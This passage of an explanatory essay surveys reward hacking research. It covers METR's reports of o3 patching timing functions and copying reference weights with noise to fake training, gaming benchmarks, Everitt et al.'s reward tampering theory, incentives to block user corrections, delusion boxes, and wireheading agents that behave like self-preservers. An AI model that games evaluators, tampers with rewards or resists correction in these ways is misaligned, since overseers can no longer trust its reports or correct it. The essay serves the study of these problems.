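The labels were perfect only for the final answers. A reward that also judged the reasoning might have marked some of these examples down, so in that sense the study seems to be a case of a misspecified reward. But a better detector of cheating programs would have changed nothing, because the training examples contained no cheating programs. The study also trained the model to imitate selected answers instead of using reinforcement learning, and Azarbal and colleagues say that their exact mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models cheat.

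### Cheating after reading about cheating

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues changed a model's behaviour without any reward. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two large collections of documents about a fictional Claude. In one collection, Claude wants to maximise reward and often hacks, while in the other it follows the user's intent and never hacks. The documents discuss reward hacking but do not demonstrate it.

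They then trained several models further on one collection or the other, which contained 149.9 million and 92.3 million tokens (word fragments) respectively. The test tasks were slightly leading. One was to write a highly persuasive review of a phone, and the hack was to exaggerate its features or play down its faults. A separate language model judged the responses and checked for reasoning about reward in a scratchpad presented to the tested models as hidden.

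| Model and measure | Before | After documents where Claude hacks | After documents where Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the series, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Largest model in the series, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The pattern had exceptions. The second-largest model did not hack more after the first collection, and the smallest did not hack less after the second. Some of the criteria, such as whether the model used pretentious language, were also so vague that a model could meet them without hacking.

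Attempts at a more blatant cheat, overwriting the function that tested the model's code, were much rarer. After light reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers, the Haiku model trained on the first collection tried this in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a Haiku model trained on neither collection. More realistic training afterwards reduced the rate to zero or nearly zero, though Hu and colleagues still found slight increases in milder kinds of hacking.

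*confusion around the term reward hacking* calls it unnatural and too broad to say that training on text has an implicit reward for predicting the text well. This usage would also make the diagnosis useless, because any unwanted habit from any kind of training would count as misspecified-reward exploitation. An engineer could no longer tell from the term whether to correct a reward or filter the training documents.

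### METR's cheating models

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in June 2025 that recent models were cheating on its tasks to get impossibly high scores. OpenAI's o3 did so especially often on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems. According to OpenAI's summary of METR's pre-release tests, o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of all attempts. But on a task that involved speeding up an operation on a graphics chip, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timing functions so that they recorded almost no time.

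In another RE-Bench task, a model has to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, or trains an existing model a little further. The resulting weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, must stay within a set distance of a reference copy. The scoring program checks the running time and the distance but not whether any training took place, so a script can copy the reference weights instead. An earlier model, o1-preview, did this after failing to speed up the script legitimately, and added random noise to the copy to simulate training.

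METR found that o3 cheated on this task almost every time. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* describes an independent attempt to reproduce this, with ten runs per prompt and a language model as judge. With the original instructions, o3 cheated in all ten runs. Its visible messages included "Real training is unnecessary for scoring". An added instruction to train its own model and not copy the reference made no difference. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced cheating to three runs in ten. When the experimenter rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague going to lunch, the cheating came back.

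The models' cheating is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that they know cheating goes against what users want and do it anyway.

It is less clear why models game the task. METR's June post noted that a model receives no reward for its scores in METR's evaluations. METR took the cheating as evidence that the model had learned to cheat for reward in training, in environments that presumably resembled the evaluations. On this view, models game tasks because they earlier learned to exploit a misspecified reward. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* treats this as plausible but not established. A well-specified reward might instead have taught the models to persist with difficult problems, and that persistence might then have carried over to problems they could solve only by cheating.

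Task gaming also covers quite different kinds of cheats. Copying the reference weights leaves the evaluator unchanged, while patching the timer alters it. So knowing whether a failure occurred in training or in response to a prompt isn't enough for us to tell whether the model gamed the evaluator or tampered with it.

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) use "specification gaming" for both gaming a training reward and gaming a task in the prompt. They explain the term with examples of agents that exploited a training reward. They then demonstrate it with models that write out long reasoning before they answer and that cheat at chess when prompted to win, but they don't examine how the models learned to cheat. Using the term for both is neither wrong nor unusual, but a reader could easily conclude that the study found a fault in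 the models' training rewards. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* adapted the chess task and three other scenarios, and o3 again cheated the most, often after being told not to. This makes the behaviour more credible but doesn't show where it came from.

### What reasoning training adds

The test suite by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gets closer to the cause. They count an action as gaming if it scores highly on an evaluation function but the developers or users did not intend it. Two of the suite's eight settings are an easy and a hard version of the same programming test.

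| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | The model withholds a link for rating its performance more often from hostile customers than from friendly ones. |
| Email assistant | The model hides an email recommending a rival email assistant more often than one recommending a different kind of assistant. |
| Data entry | One task file is empty, and the model invents an answer that passes a loose format check. |
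| Sales | The model reaches its quota by recording an invalid sale. |
| Programming, easy and hard | The model's program passes every test, including one with a wrong expected answer. |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | The model picks a wrong answer after learning that the grader favours it. |
| Multiple choice, reward action | The model picks a misaligned action because the prompt attaches a high reward to it. |

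In most settings a single run can show the cheat. In the first two it can't, since a model might forget a link or ignore an email for innocent reasons, so the measure is a difference between two conditions:

gaming rate = max(0, rate with the incentive − rate without it).

If a model withheld the link from 30% of hostile customers and 10% of friendly ones, its gaming rate would be 20%.

Every tested frontier model gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 gamed them the most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 the least.

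The study compared four pairs of models to measure the effect of reasoning training. In each pair, developers had trained the second model from the first, using reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model gamed more in all four pairs, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. With increases of that size, a gaming rate of 10% would rise to between about 13% and 27%. The average increase was 301% in the programming and data-entry settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because so much of the training consisted of programming problems.

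This is good evidence that reasoning training increases task gaming, but reasoning training changes many things at once. It may have reinforced cheats that later spread to new tasks, in which case the flaw was in the training reward. It may also have taught general styles of reasoning that make cheating more likely even when the reward is correct. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't separate these two explanations without access to the training environments. Ability also matters, since some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the data-entry task to cheat.

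Letting a trained model reason more had a weaker effect. All six models in this comparison gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting where the effect reversed. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning, which doesn't fit the idea that cheating always requires deliberation.

Two changes to the prompt reduced some task gaming without changing the models or their training rewards. The first gave the model a way out of impossible tasks. It sharply reduced gaming by the OpenAI models and Grok, but the rates for the others stayed level or rose slightly. In data entry, it brought the rate below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. The second change told the model not to use the specific exploit. Gaming fell almost to zero in the sales setting but only slightly in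 the programming ones. A real user would also rarely know which exploit to forbid.

### Models that care about the grade

Suppose a model in training works out how developers score it and wants a high score. It flatters the user because it expects the preference model to score flattery highly. Misspecified-reward exploitation here looks a lot like task gaming, with training itself as the task. *confusion around the term reward hacking* accepts this. The only difference is that the model has inferred the task and the measure of success, which might not matter much. But the essay adds that the overlap arises only for a reward-seeker, that its author knows of no observed case, and that a vocabulary shouldn't assume that such models exist.

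Others think reward-seekers are likely enough for the overlap to matter. One reader of the essay replied that a reward-seeker that fully understands its situation games a task whenever it hacks its reward. Anders argues in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* that reinforcement learning favours models that seek reward within the current episode, and judges them the most likely kind to emerge. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports early signs of similar motivations, though it says related goals may be as plausible as wanting reward itself.

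Researchers at OpenAI also found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as parts of their training progressed. This is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than it may seem, since a model can think about how a task will be graded in order to understand what the user wants. A good score doesn't show whether a model seeks reward for its own sake either, because models can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Whether any model does so is as much a question about wireheading as about cheating.

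Even if reward-seekers turn out to be common, gaming the training reward would be only one form of task gaming in the broad sense. A reward-seeker that cheats on a user's tests after training would still exploit no training reward. Correcting the training reward could remove a reward-seeker's reason to cheat in training but have no effect on a model that learned to cheat from documents.

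## Reward tampering

In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues divide reward hacking into reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes its reward, and reward tampering, in which it modifies that process. A tampering agent changes its objective until the world already satisfies it, instead of taking advantage of a badly written objective as it is. By this distinction, METR's example of copying the reference weights is reward gaming, and its example of patching the timer is reward tampering.

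Everitt and colleagues doubt that locking or encrypting the reward process will prevent tampering indefinitely, since a capable enough agent may get around most defences. They instead try to design agents that have nothing to gain by tampering, even if they are able to do it. Their remedies differ according to what the agent would tamper with, so their work is also relevant to whether the kinds of tampering are distinct.

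### The evaluator and its input

The 2019 version of "Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning" lists three targets for tampering: the reward function, the feedback that trains it, and the reward function's input. The 2021 revision combines the first two.

In reward-function tampering, the agent breaks the conditions under which the implemented reward function would match the intended one. These conditions might include that only the designer edits the program, or that people give feedback freely. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an automated system administrator finds a variable in the computer's memory that rises and falls exactly with its reward. It raises the variable far above the normal range, then encrypts the whole system so that nobody can lower it.

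In input tampering, the agent pushes the relation between the world and the evaluator's measurements outside its intended range. That range allows harmless variation, such as the change in a camera's view when a robot turns its head. A self-driving car would be tampering with its input if it used a bug in its satellite receiver to appear to be at its destination and then stopped driving. In the extreme case, sometimes called a delusion box, the agent controls everything the evaluator receives.

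### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues analyse both kinds with causal influence diagrams, which are drawings of a decision problem. A square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for a quantity the agent maximises, and a circle for any other variable. A solid arrow means one thing directly affects another. A dotted arrow into a square means the agent knows the value at the arrow's start when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

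An agent has a usable incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from an action to a reward, because the agent can influence only what is downstream of its decisions and gains only by influencing what is upstream of its reward. For the cleaning robot whose camera photographs the living-room floor, the dirt on the floor and the view through the lens both lie on such a path. The weather does not, because the robot cannot affect it, though it changes how much mud people bring in. The robot's paint is also off the path, since the robot's actions scratch it but the scratches do not affect the reward.

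Everitt and colleagues make one exception. They do not count an incentive to influence an item as a tampering incentive if every path from the item to the reward passes through the agent's own later decisions. In that case, the agent's only reason to influence the item is to get better information, as a robot might by cleaning its navigation sensor.

Write A₁ for the agent's first action, S₂ for the state of the task a step later, Θ₂ for the settings of the reward function at that time, and R₂ for the reward. Two of the paths are

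A₁ → S₂ → R₂ and A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂.

The agent earns reward along the first path by doing something in the world, and along the second by changing how the evaluator scores the world. For input tampering, the unwanted path is A₁ → C₂ → O₂ → R₂, where C₂ is the condition of the camera and O₂ is the picture it takes.

A path in the diagram shows only that the agent may gain from tampering. If the reward function already gives every state the maximum, for instance, the agent has nothing to gain by changing it. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists reward tampering, deception and manipulation among several safety problems that researchers have modelled with causal diagrams of this family.

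### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's running example is a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. The reward at each step is

R = (diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal area).

The diamond setting starts at +1 and the rock setting at −1, as the user wants. But each setting is also a tile on the grid, and it flips between +1 and −1 when the agent walks onto it. These tiles represent a reward program on a computer that the agent could reach.

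In a variant for input tampering, the evaluator's view covers only the four squares above and to the right of the agent, and it counts the visible diamonds in the goal area. Each time the agent visits a certain tile, a false diamond appears on one of the four squares and stays in view as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. A fifth visit would clear the false diamonds.

Suppose the environment contains one diamond and three rocks, and the goal area has room for all of them. Suppose also that, in the camera variant, all four visible squares can lie inside the goal area.

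| Route | Reward per step at the end | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Push the diamond into the goal area | 1 | 1 |
| Flip the rock setting, then push in the diamond and all three rocks | 4 | −2 |
| Tape four false diamonds over the camera and walk to the goal area | 4 | 0 |

In the published code, DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, objects count on every step they are in the goal area, so timing matters. A separate hidden score measures what the user wanted. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps. An honest agent that delivers the diamond at step 10 collects a reward of 90. A tampering agent also delivers the diamond at step 10, but then flips the rock setting at step 20 and delivers rocks at steps 40, 60 and 80. Its reward is 90 + 60 + 40 + 20 = 210, and its hidden score is 90 − 60 − 40 − 20 = −30. If the episode lasted only 30 steps, both agents would collect 20 and flipping the setting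 would gain nothing, although the diagram would still contain the path through the settings.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

An ordinary agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward function because it expects the altered function to score its later behaviour. At time t, the agent chooses the plan with the highest total of R(Sₖ; Θₖ) over future steps k, where Θₖ is the function's settings at step k. Everitt and colleagues propose that the agent instead maximise the total of R(Sₖ; Θₜ), which keeps the settings fixed at their present values. They call this current-reward-function optimisation. They suggest that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose it, in 2007, for programs that can rewrite all of their own code.

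At the start of the 100-step episode, the rock setting is −1. An agent of this type values the tampering plan at −30 and the honest plan at 90, so it chooses the honest plan. It could still flip the setting, but it judges plans by the current setting, under which rocks reduce the reward. The design requires an agent that can compute the reward for situations it has not visited, which is often feasible because the reward function is usually a program.

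In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the idea on a version of the grid where the agent pushes words around to change the rules. A standard agent quickly learned to tamper, but an agent that used the current reward function did not. The standard agent seemed better because it collected more reward, but the other agent was much better at collecting diamonds.

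The remedy raises another problem because the agent's goals can change. If something flips the rock setting halfway through, the agent will start pursuing rocks, even though its earlier plan assumed it would not. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to handle this.

**Agents that plan for the change.** This form of the remedy removes the incentive to inflate the reward but may introduce an incentive to entrench the present reward function. The agent predicts that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then, so it has a reason to keep the present one in place and go on collecting diamonds. In the diagram, the path runs from the first action through the later settings to the second action, and then to the state that the present function scores. This protects the function from accidents and attackers, but it also gives the agent a reason to stop the user from correcting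 a mistake in it. Blocking a correction can itself be reward-function tampering under the 2021 definition, since it may break one of the conditions that would have brought the implemented function into line with the intended one.

An agent that ignores changes to its reward function plans as if all its future actions will serve the current one. It has no reason to alter the function or protect it, so it lets the user make corrections. But it also has no reason to avoid changing the function by accident. It might walk over the rock tile because the tile lies on the shortest route to the diamond, and then begin hauling rocks. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites earlier work by Everitt and others that found the same risk of self-modification through indifference.

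The indifferent agent may also do things that no later correction can undo. Suppose it can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop, and can predict that the user will want only a million diamonds. It starts the process anyway, because its current reward function rewards every diamond. By the time the user changes the function, neither the user nor the agent can stop the process.

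Designers may not be able to choose freely between these forms. Everitt and colleagues note that some learning algorithms naturally take the change into account and others ignore it. SARSA, which learns the value of the actions the agent will actually take, may take it into account, while Q-learning, which learns the value of the best action available, may ignore it.

### Learning a reward from feedback

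Many systems learn their reward function from human feedback while operating. People can then correct mistakes, but *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* points out that the feedback also becomes a target for optimisation. An agent that can influence the feedback can influence what it will be rewarded for.

Everitt and colleagues work through a small example in which the user wants diamonds and an expert has just truthfully reported this. The agent has two actions left. Each attempt to find a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, while rocks are always available. The agent can also consult a fool, who always answers "rock". It earns a reward of 1 for each delivery that matches the latest feedback.

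An agent that looks for diamonds twice has an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. An agent that asks the fool and then fetches a rock gets 1, so an ordinary agent asks the fool. An agent that ignores changes to its reward function values the rock at 0, based on the feedback it already has, so it looks for diamonds.

Uninfluenceable learning, which has two versions, leads to the same choice in another way. It makes the agent pursue a reward function that its actions cannot change.

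- In direct learning, the agent treats feedback as evidence about what the user wanted all along. The fool would say "rock" whatever the user wanted, so the fool's answer is no evidence at all.
- In the counterfactual version, the agent works out which reward function the feedback would have produced if it had followed some safe policy chosen by the designers. If the safe policy never consults the fool, the answer remains diamonds.

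Either way, the value of a rock is 0. The diagram has no path from the agent's actions to the function it is trying to satisfy.

These agents have an advantage over indifferent ones because they have a reason to seek good feedback and keep the feedback channel working. If the expert had not yet spoken, a direct learner could gain by asking. But direct learning needs an accurate model of how feedback relates to the user's wishes, and the counterfactual version needs accurate predictions of what would have happened under the safe policy. A direct learner that mistook the fool for an expert would fetch rocks, believing that the user wanted them. As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in the learning process itself, so that the user can replace the process if it goes wrong.

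### Rewards that false pictures do not raise

None of these changes stops the agent from taping false diamonds over the camera. Today's reward function counts the diamonds in the picture, so it gives a reward of 4 to a planned future in which the picture contains four false ones, and the agent carries out the plan. Taping over the camera doesn't alter the reward function, so holding that function fixed makes no difference.

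In principle, the same method could work one link earlier, with the agent judging future scenes by how today's uncovered camera would have shown them. This is difficult in practice because the designer usually can't write down the relation between the whole world and a camera image. That relation is far more complex than a reward function, which is typically a program on a nearby computer that the designer can give the agent access to.

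One alternative is to base the reward on the full history of the agent's actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues show that some history-based reward function avoids input tampering whenever a deterministic policy can do the task reliably. In their grid, the function could give reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and then stops. But anyone able to write that function could more easily program the three moves directly. A useful history-based function would have to recognise success by any route that doesn't involve tampering, which is much harder to write.

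Bill Hibbard made a more promising proposal in 2012, which is to base the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world. An agent that plans ahead estimates the state of the world to predict what it will observe. If it tapes pictures over its camera, knowing where the real diamond is is still useful, because it could later remove the pictures and look. If the reward depends on the diamond's estimated position, the agent gets no reward for the pictures.

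For this to work, observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is done, and the reward function must read the agent's beliefs correctly. If it misreads them, the agent can game it by entering belief states that the function scores too highly. Retraining can also change how the agent encodes its beliefs. One model might encode 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might encode it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function made for the first model would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent could again either plan for the change or ignore it, but here the change is to its predictive model rather than its reward function.

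Everitt and colleagues argue that the agents they describe would not deceive themselves, because these agents choose actions by their present beliefs about the future. An agent that considers scrambling its memory correctly predicts that this will put no diamonds in the goal area. In the diagram, the agent's future memory affects its reward only through its later decision, so the memory is valuable only as information.

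Belief-based and history-based rewards do not, in turn, stop the agent from replacing the reward function. Once a new function is in place, the old one can no longer withhold anything. The remedies therefore come apart:

| Remedy | Incentive to change the evaluator or its feedback | Incentive to falsify its input |
|---|---|---|
| Current reward function, planning for changes | Removes the incentive to inflate the reward, but gives one to block corrections | Leaves it |
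| Current reward function, ignoring changes | Removes it | Leaves it |
| Uninfluenceable learning | Removes it if the agent's model of the feedback is right | Leaves it |
| History-based rewards | Leaves it | Removes it in principle |
| Belief-based rewards | Leaves it | Removes it if the evaluator reads the beliefs correctly |

This is the best theoretical evidence that reward-function tampering and input tampering are distinct. Each has a remedy that does not affect the other, as the repair test requires. The remedies can also be combined. Under the paper's assumptions, an agent that has belief-based rewards, judges the future by its current reward function and ignores changes to that function has no incentive for either kind of tampering.

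This combination does not prevent reward gaming. If a game gives too many points for circling in a lagoon, an agent that judges the future by the current scoring rule will circle, and an accurate belief that it is circling will not lower the score. Everitt and colleagues state that their design principles leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function. The history-based remedy is an exception, because a function that rewards only the three correct moves has the right behaviour written into it and so would also rule out gaming. It is therefore poor evidence for separating input tampering from gaming. Belief-based rewards are better evidence because they target the false pictures more narrowly.

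All of this concerns incentives, which need not match behaviour. Everitt and colleagues study incentives because these indicate what increasingly capable agents would tend to do, but they accept that training data, algorithms and chance also affect what an actual agent does. The proofs assume that time comes in clear steps, that actions and observations pass through well-defined channels, and that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive because it infers incentives from a given causal graph. If the graph omits a path, the analysis will miss any incentive that depends on that path.

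### How far the division holds

Drawing the graph requires deciding which part of the world is the reward function. A standard decision process doesn't label that part, so flipping a tile is just another move to a state with higher reward. Nobody can identify it as tampering until someone separates the reward settings from the rest of the state. The program that computes reward in DeepMind's code never changes during an episode and looks up the tiles much as it looks up the rocks, so one could instead call the program the reward function and the tiles part of its input.

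The label still matters because it changes what the remedy does. If the designer tells the agent that the settings belong to the reward function, the agent fixes them at their present values and assigns the tampering plan −30. If the designer instead treats the whole program as the function and the tiles as part of the scene, the agent uses the program to evaluate a future with the rock tile flipped, gets 210, and tampers, leaving rocks in the goal area. The second designer has drawn the boundary in the wrong place for this remedy. The right place may be hard to find in larger systems. If a language model grades answers by following instructions that it reads from a file, the instructions could reasonably count as part of the evaluator or as part of its input.

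In a second concession, Everitt and colleagues describe input tampering as a specific variety of gaming, in which false input makes the implemented reward function give undeserved reward. On this view, the mistake lies in an evaluator that rewards the appearance of diamonds without checking for fakes. They reply that gaming is the wider category, because an agent can reach a state that the evaluator scores too highly, such as the lagoon, without disturbing the relation between the world and the measurement. Belief-based rewards remove the gain from false input, but an agent can still gain by going to the lagoon.

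That reply justifies a separate name for input tampering, but it still doesn't cleanly separate gaming from tampering. Improving the evaluator, the usual fix for gaming, might also teach it to recognise taped pictures. The question from the 2019 version, whether the agent exploited the process or modified it, has two correct answers here, because the agent modified the camera and exploited an evaluator that relied on it. The question works much better for the lagoon, where the agent modified nothing, and for the rock tile, where the agent changed the scoring rule itself.

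Both definitions depend on what the designer intended. A robot that wipes a smeared lens and one that smears a clean lens both change how the photograph relates to the floor, and only the designer's intended range for that relation makes the first maintenance and the second tampering. A user's correction and an agent's sabotage may change the same line of the reward program, and Everitt and colleagues separate them by who started the change and whom it benefits. The designer's intention also determines what the measurement is supposed to track. A camera with a picture taped over its lens still photographs what is in front of it, but the photograph no longer tracks the features that matter for the task.

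So nobody could identify tampering from a physical description of the agent and its surroundings alone. But whether a remedy works does not depend on the designer's intention in the same way. If the designer decided that smeared lenses were acceptable, they would no longer call the smearing tampering, but a belief-based reward that tracked the actual dirt would still remove the robot's incentive to smear the lenses.

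## Wireheading

The term "wireheading" comes from experiments that put wires in rats' brains. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that electrical stimulation of certain brain regions worked as a reward. Everitt and colleagues recount that the rats soon pressed a button for stimulation so compulsively that they forgot to eat and sleep. Patients with therapeutic electrodes in their brains have behaved similarly.

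A rat normally has to find and eat food before the food affects its reward system. The electrode stimulated that system directly. The rats also seemed to want the stimulation more than anything else. The original case therefore combined an intervention at a particular point in the reward process with an animal that wanted the result. Writers on machine agents have used "wireheading" for both the intervention and the wanting, and either can occur without the other.

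### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) formalized the machine version of wireheading. Everything the agent observes first passes through a "delusion box", which runs a program the agent chooses. If the environment outputs oᵉ and the program is d, the agent observes d(oᵉ). At the start, d leaves oᵉ unchanged.

Ring and Orseau compare four variants of AIXI that value different things. AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected value. No real computer could run it, but it indicates what an agent of unlimited ability would do.

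| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in each observation | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal achieved, the sooner the better | Produces the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
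| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Avoids relying on it, because the box hides the world it wants to learn about |

The reinforcement-learning agent has to believe that the box probably exists. Let P be its estimate of that probability, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth more than P. Not using it is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if every world without a box pays the full reward. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

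P > 1/(2 − r̄).

The agent needs to be about 67% sure if honest work brings an average of 0.5, and about 91% sure if it brings 0.9.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents use the box even though they receive no reward signal, so an agent can have reason to falsify its observations without wanting reward. The knowledge-seeking agent has the same access to the box and mostly leaves it alone, so access isn't enough to produce the behaviour.

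Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), points out that these arguments are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau themselves call most of them "arguments". Hibbard also thought the knowledge-seeking agent was too specialised to be a general remedy. For example, a robot built only to gain knowledge would have no particular reason to do other tasks, such as cleaning a floor.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) simulates the reinforcement-learning case in a small maze. The agent looks for a tile that dispenses reward until a "self-modification" tile comes within the six steps it can plan ahead, then heads straight for that tile. Afterwards everything it observes is maximally rewarding, and it does nothing useful again.

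A wireheaded agent may still act to preserve itself. Ring and Orseau also consider worlds that can rewrite the agent's code. There, a reinforcement-learning agent that has fixed its reward at the maximum can lose reward only if something changes its code. They argue that, in a simple special case, the optimal agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to survive.

### Removing the incentive

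Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to design an agent that learns from reward but gains nothing by falsifying it. Their example is a chess program that could alter its own sensor to report a win forever. A judge looks at the board and issues the true reward, which the sensor may distort before it reaches the program. The program treats the reward it receives as evidence about what the judge values, and chooses moves to reach positions the judge values.

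This doesn't yet solve the problem. Suppose the program can reach either a neutral position or a loss. It gives a probability of 2/3 to the hypothesis that the judge scores a loss at −1, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that the judge scores it at +1. Both hypotheses score the neutral position at 0. If the program loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, the evidence fits only a judge who scores a loss at +1, and the program will conclude that it did well.

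Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict what the agent may do. The agent has two forecasts of the reward r in any state s. B(r | s) is the probability that it will see r, and C(r | s) is the probability that an undistorted reward would be r, given its uncertainty about the judge. The agent may take an action only if B and C agree in every state that could result. If it deliberately loses with the sensor fixed at 1, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, but C assigns it only 1/3, so the rule forbids this.

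| Plan | Value without the rule | Value with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the neutral position | 0 | 0 |
| Lose, with an honest sensor | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Lose, with the sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | Forbidden |

Under the rule, the agent can't choose an action because it expects the resulting evidence to push its beliefs about the judge in a convenient direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't change your belief that there is milk inside, though seeing the milk should. They prove that the value of an action then reduces to

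V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s),

summed over states s and over hypotheses u about what the judge values. The observed reward no longer appears in the formula. In a toy model with 20 states, an ordinary agent always chose a false sensor that reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent's rule left it only states with honest sensors.

The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also requires the designer to supply forecasts that agree whenever the sensor works, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this reliably. The agent could still break its sensor by accident, or somebody else could.

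### A place or an aim

Everitt and colleagues report that people sometimes use "wireheading" for tampering with the program that computes the reward, or with its output. They class this as reward-function tampering and the delusion box as input tampering. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses the word more narrowly, for direct tampering with the signal that enters the learning algorithm, such as setting the memory register that holds the reward. It puts changes to the reward function in a separate category.

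Others also count false inputs as wireheading. Everitt and Hutter's chess program wireheads by modifying its sensors, and Africa and Ting include any interference with how rewards are computed or observed. One reader of *Clarifying wireheading terminology* also groups all kinds of tampering together, arguing that one design would prevent them all. In that design, the agent judges plans by applying its current values to its model of the world. Another reader replied that the current values might favour tampering. The proposal also combines separate remedies for reward-function tampering and input tampering, so it is weak evidence that the two are a single mechanism.

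"Wireheading" can also describe a motive, namely the agent's desire for the reward signal itself. The reader who groups the kinds together describes classical wireheading as an AI working out that interfering with the signal would raise its reward, and interfering for that reason.

Two of the uses define wireheading by where in the reward process it occurs, though one covers only the reward function and the other covers all tampering. The third use defines it by aim. Two invented cases show that the location and the aim do not always go together.

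Suppose the cleaning robot's only goal is to get points. It could break into the score file, but guessing the password would take all night and sweeping the living room takes ten minutes, so it sweeps. The dirt is gone, the camera has a clear view and the score is correct. The reward process involves no wireheading, but the robot has exactly the aim that worries people. If the owner switched to an easily guessed password, the robot would probably stop sweeping and break into the file instead.

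Suppose a program generates random lists of commands for the robot, runs each one and keeps the list with the highest score. One list happens to write the largest possible number into the score file, so the program keeps it. This is wireheading under even the narrowest definition based on where the interference occurs, although the list of commands has no desires.

The search aims at a high score in a weak sense, but the list it keeps does not. If the owner moved the score to a different file, the list would keep writing to the old one, while a robot seeking points would look for the new one. The two also need different repairs, because locking the file would stop the list for good but would only make cheating harder for the robot.

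In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), reinforcement-learning agents could refill their own reward signal. They did worse at the task with this signal than with no signal at all, and a modest penalty for refilling it restored their performance. The penalty would deter an agent that wanted the signal, but it would also weaken a habit that training had reinforced, so the result doesn't show whether the agents wanted the signal or had only learned the habit.

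Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward hacking from reward-seeking in the same way. The boat in CoastRunners hacked its reward without any concept of reward. A language model might seek reward without hacking it, for example by declining to hard-code the answers to some tests only because it expects a grader to catch it.

### Whether training produces agents that want reward

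Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent values reward by definition. Turner argues in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that training does not produce such agents by default. A 2023 note limits this claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning through a model of the world.

In these methods, reward is a number in the rule that updates the policy, and the policy may never receive it as an input. The update strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded actions. In a cleaning robot, those computations might locate dirt and move the robot toward it. If the robot has never overwritten its score, no reward has ever strengthened overwriting. The definition of reinforcement learning therefore doesn't imply that the trained robot wants reward.

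Turner also predicts that trained agents won't come to value reward above all else. The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. Its example is an agent that would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza.

Language models that cheat on tests by hard-coding the expected answers don't refute this prediction, because that is specification gaming. The prediction concerns reward optimisation, such as overwriting a reward function so that it returns the largest possible number, or searching for the exact input that a particular reward model scores highest. Amodei and colleagues' 2016 account of reward hacking covered both specification gaming and reward optimisation, so it's easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other. A model's written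 reasoning often doesn't show whether the model is pursuing reward. "I should do this to get a higher reward" may express a desire for reward, but it may also be a loose way of talking about doing well, an echo of text about AI, or a step towards some other goal.

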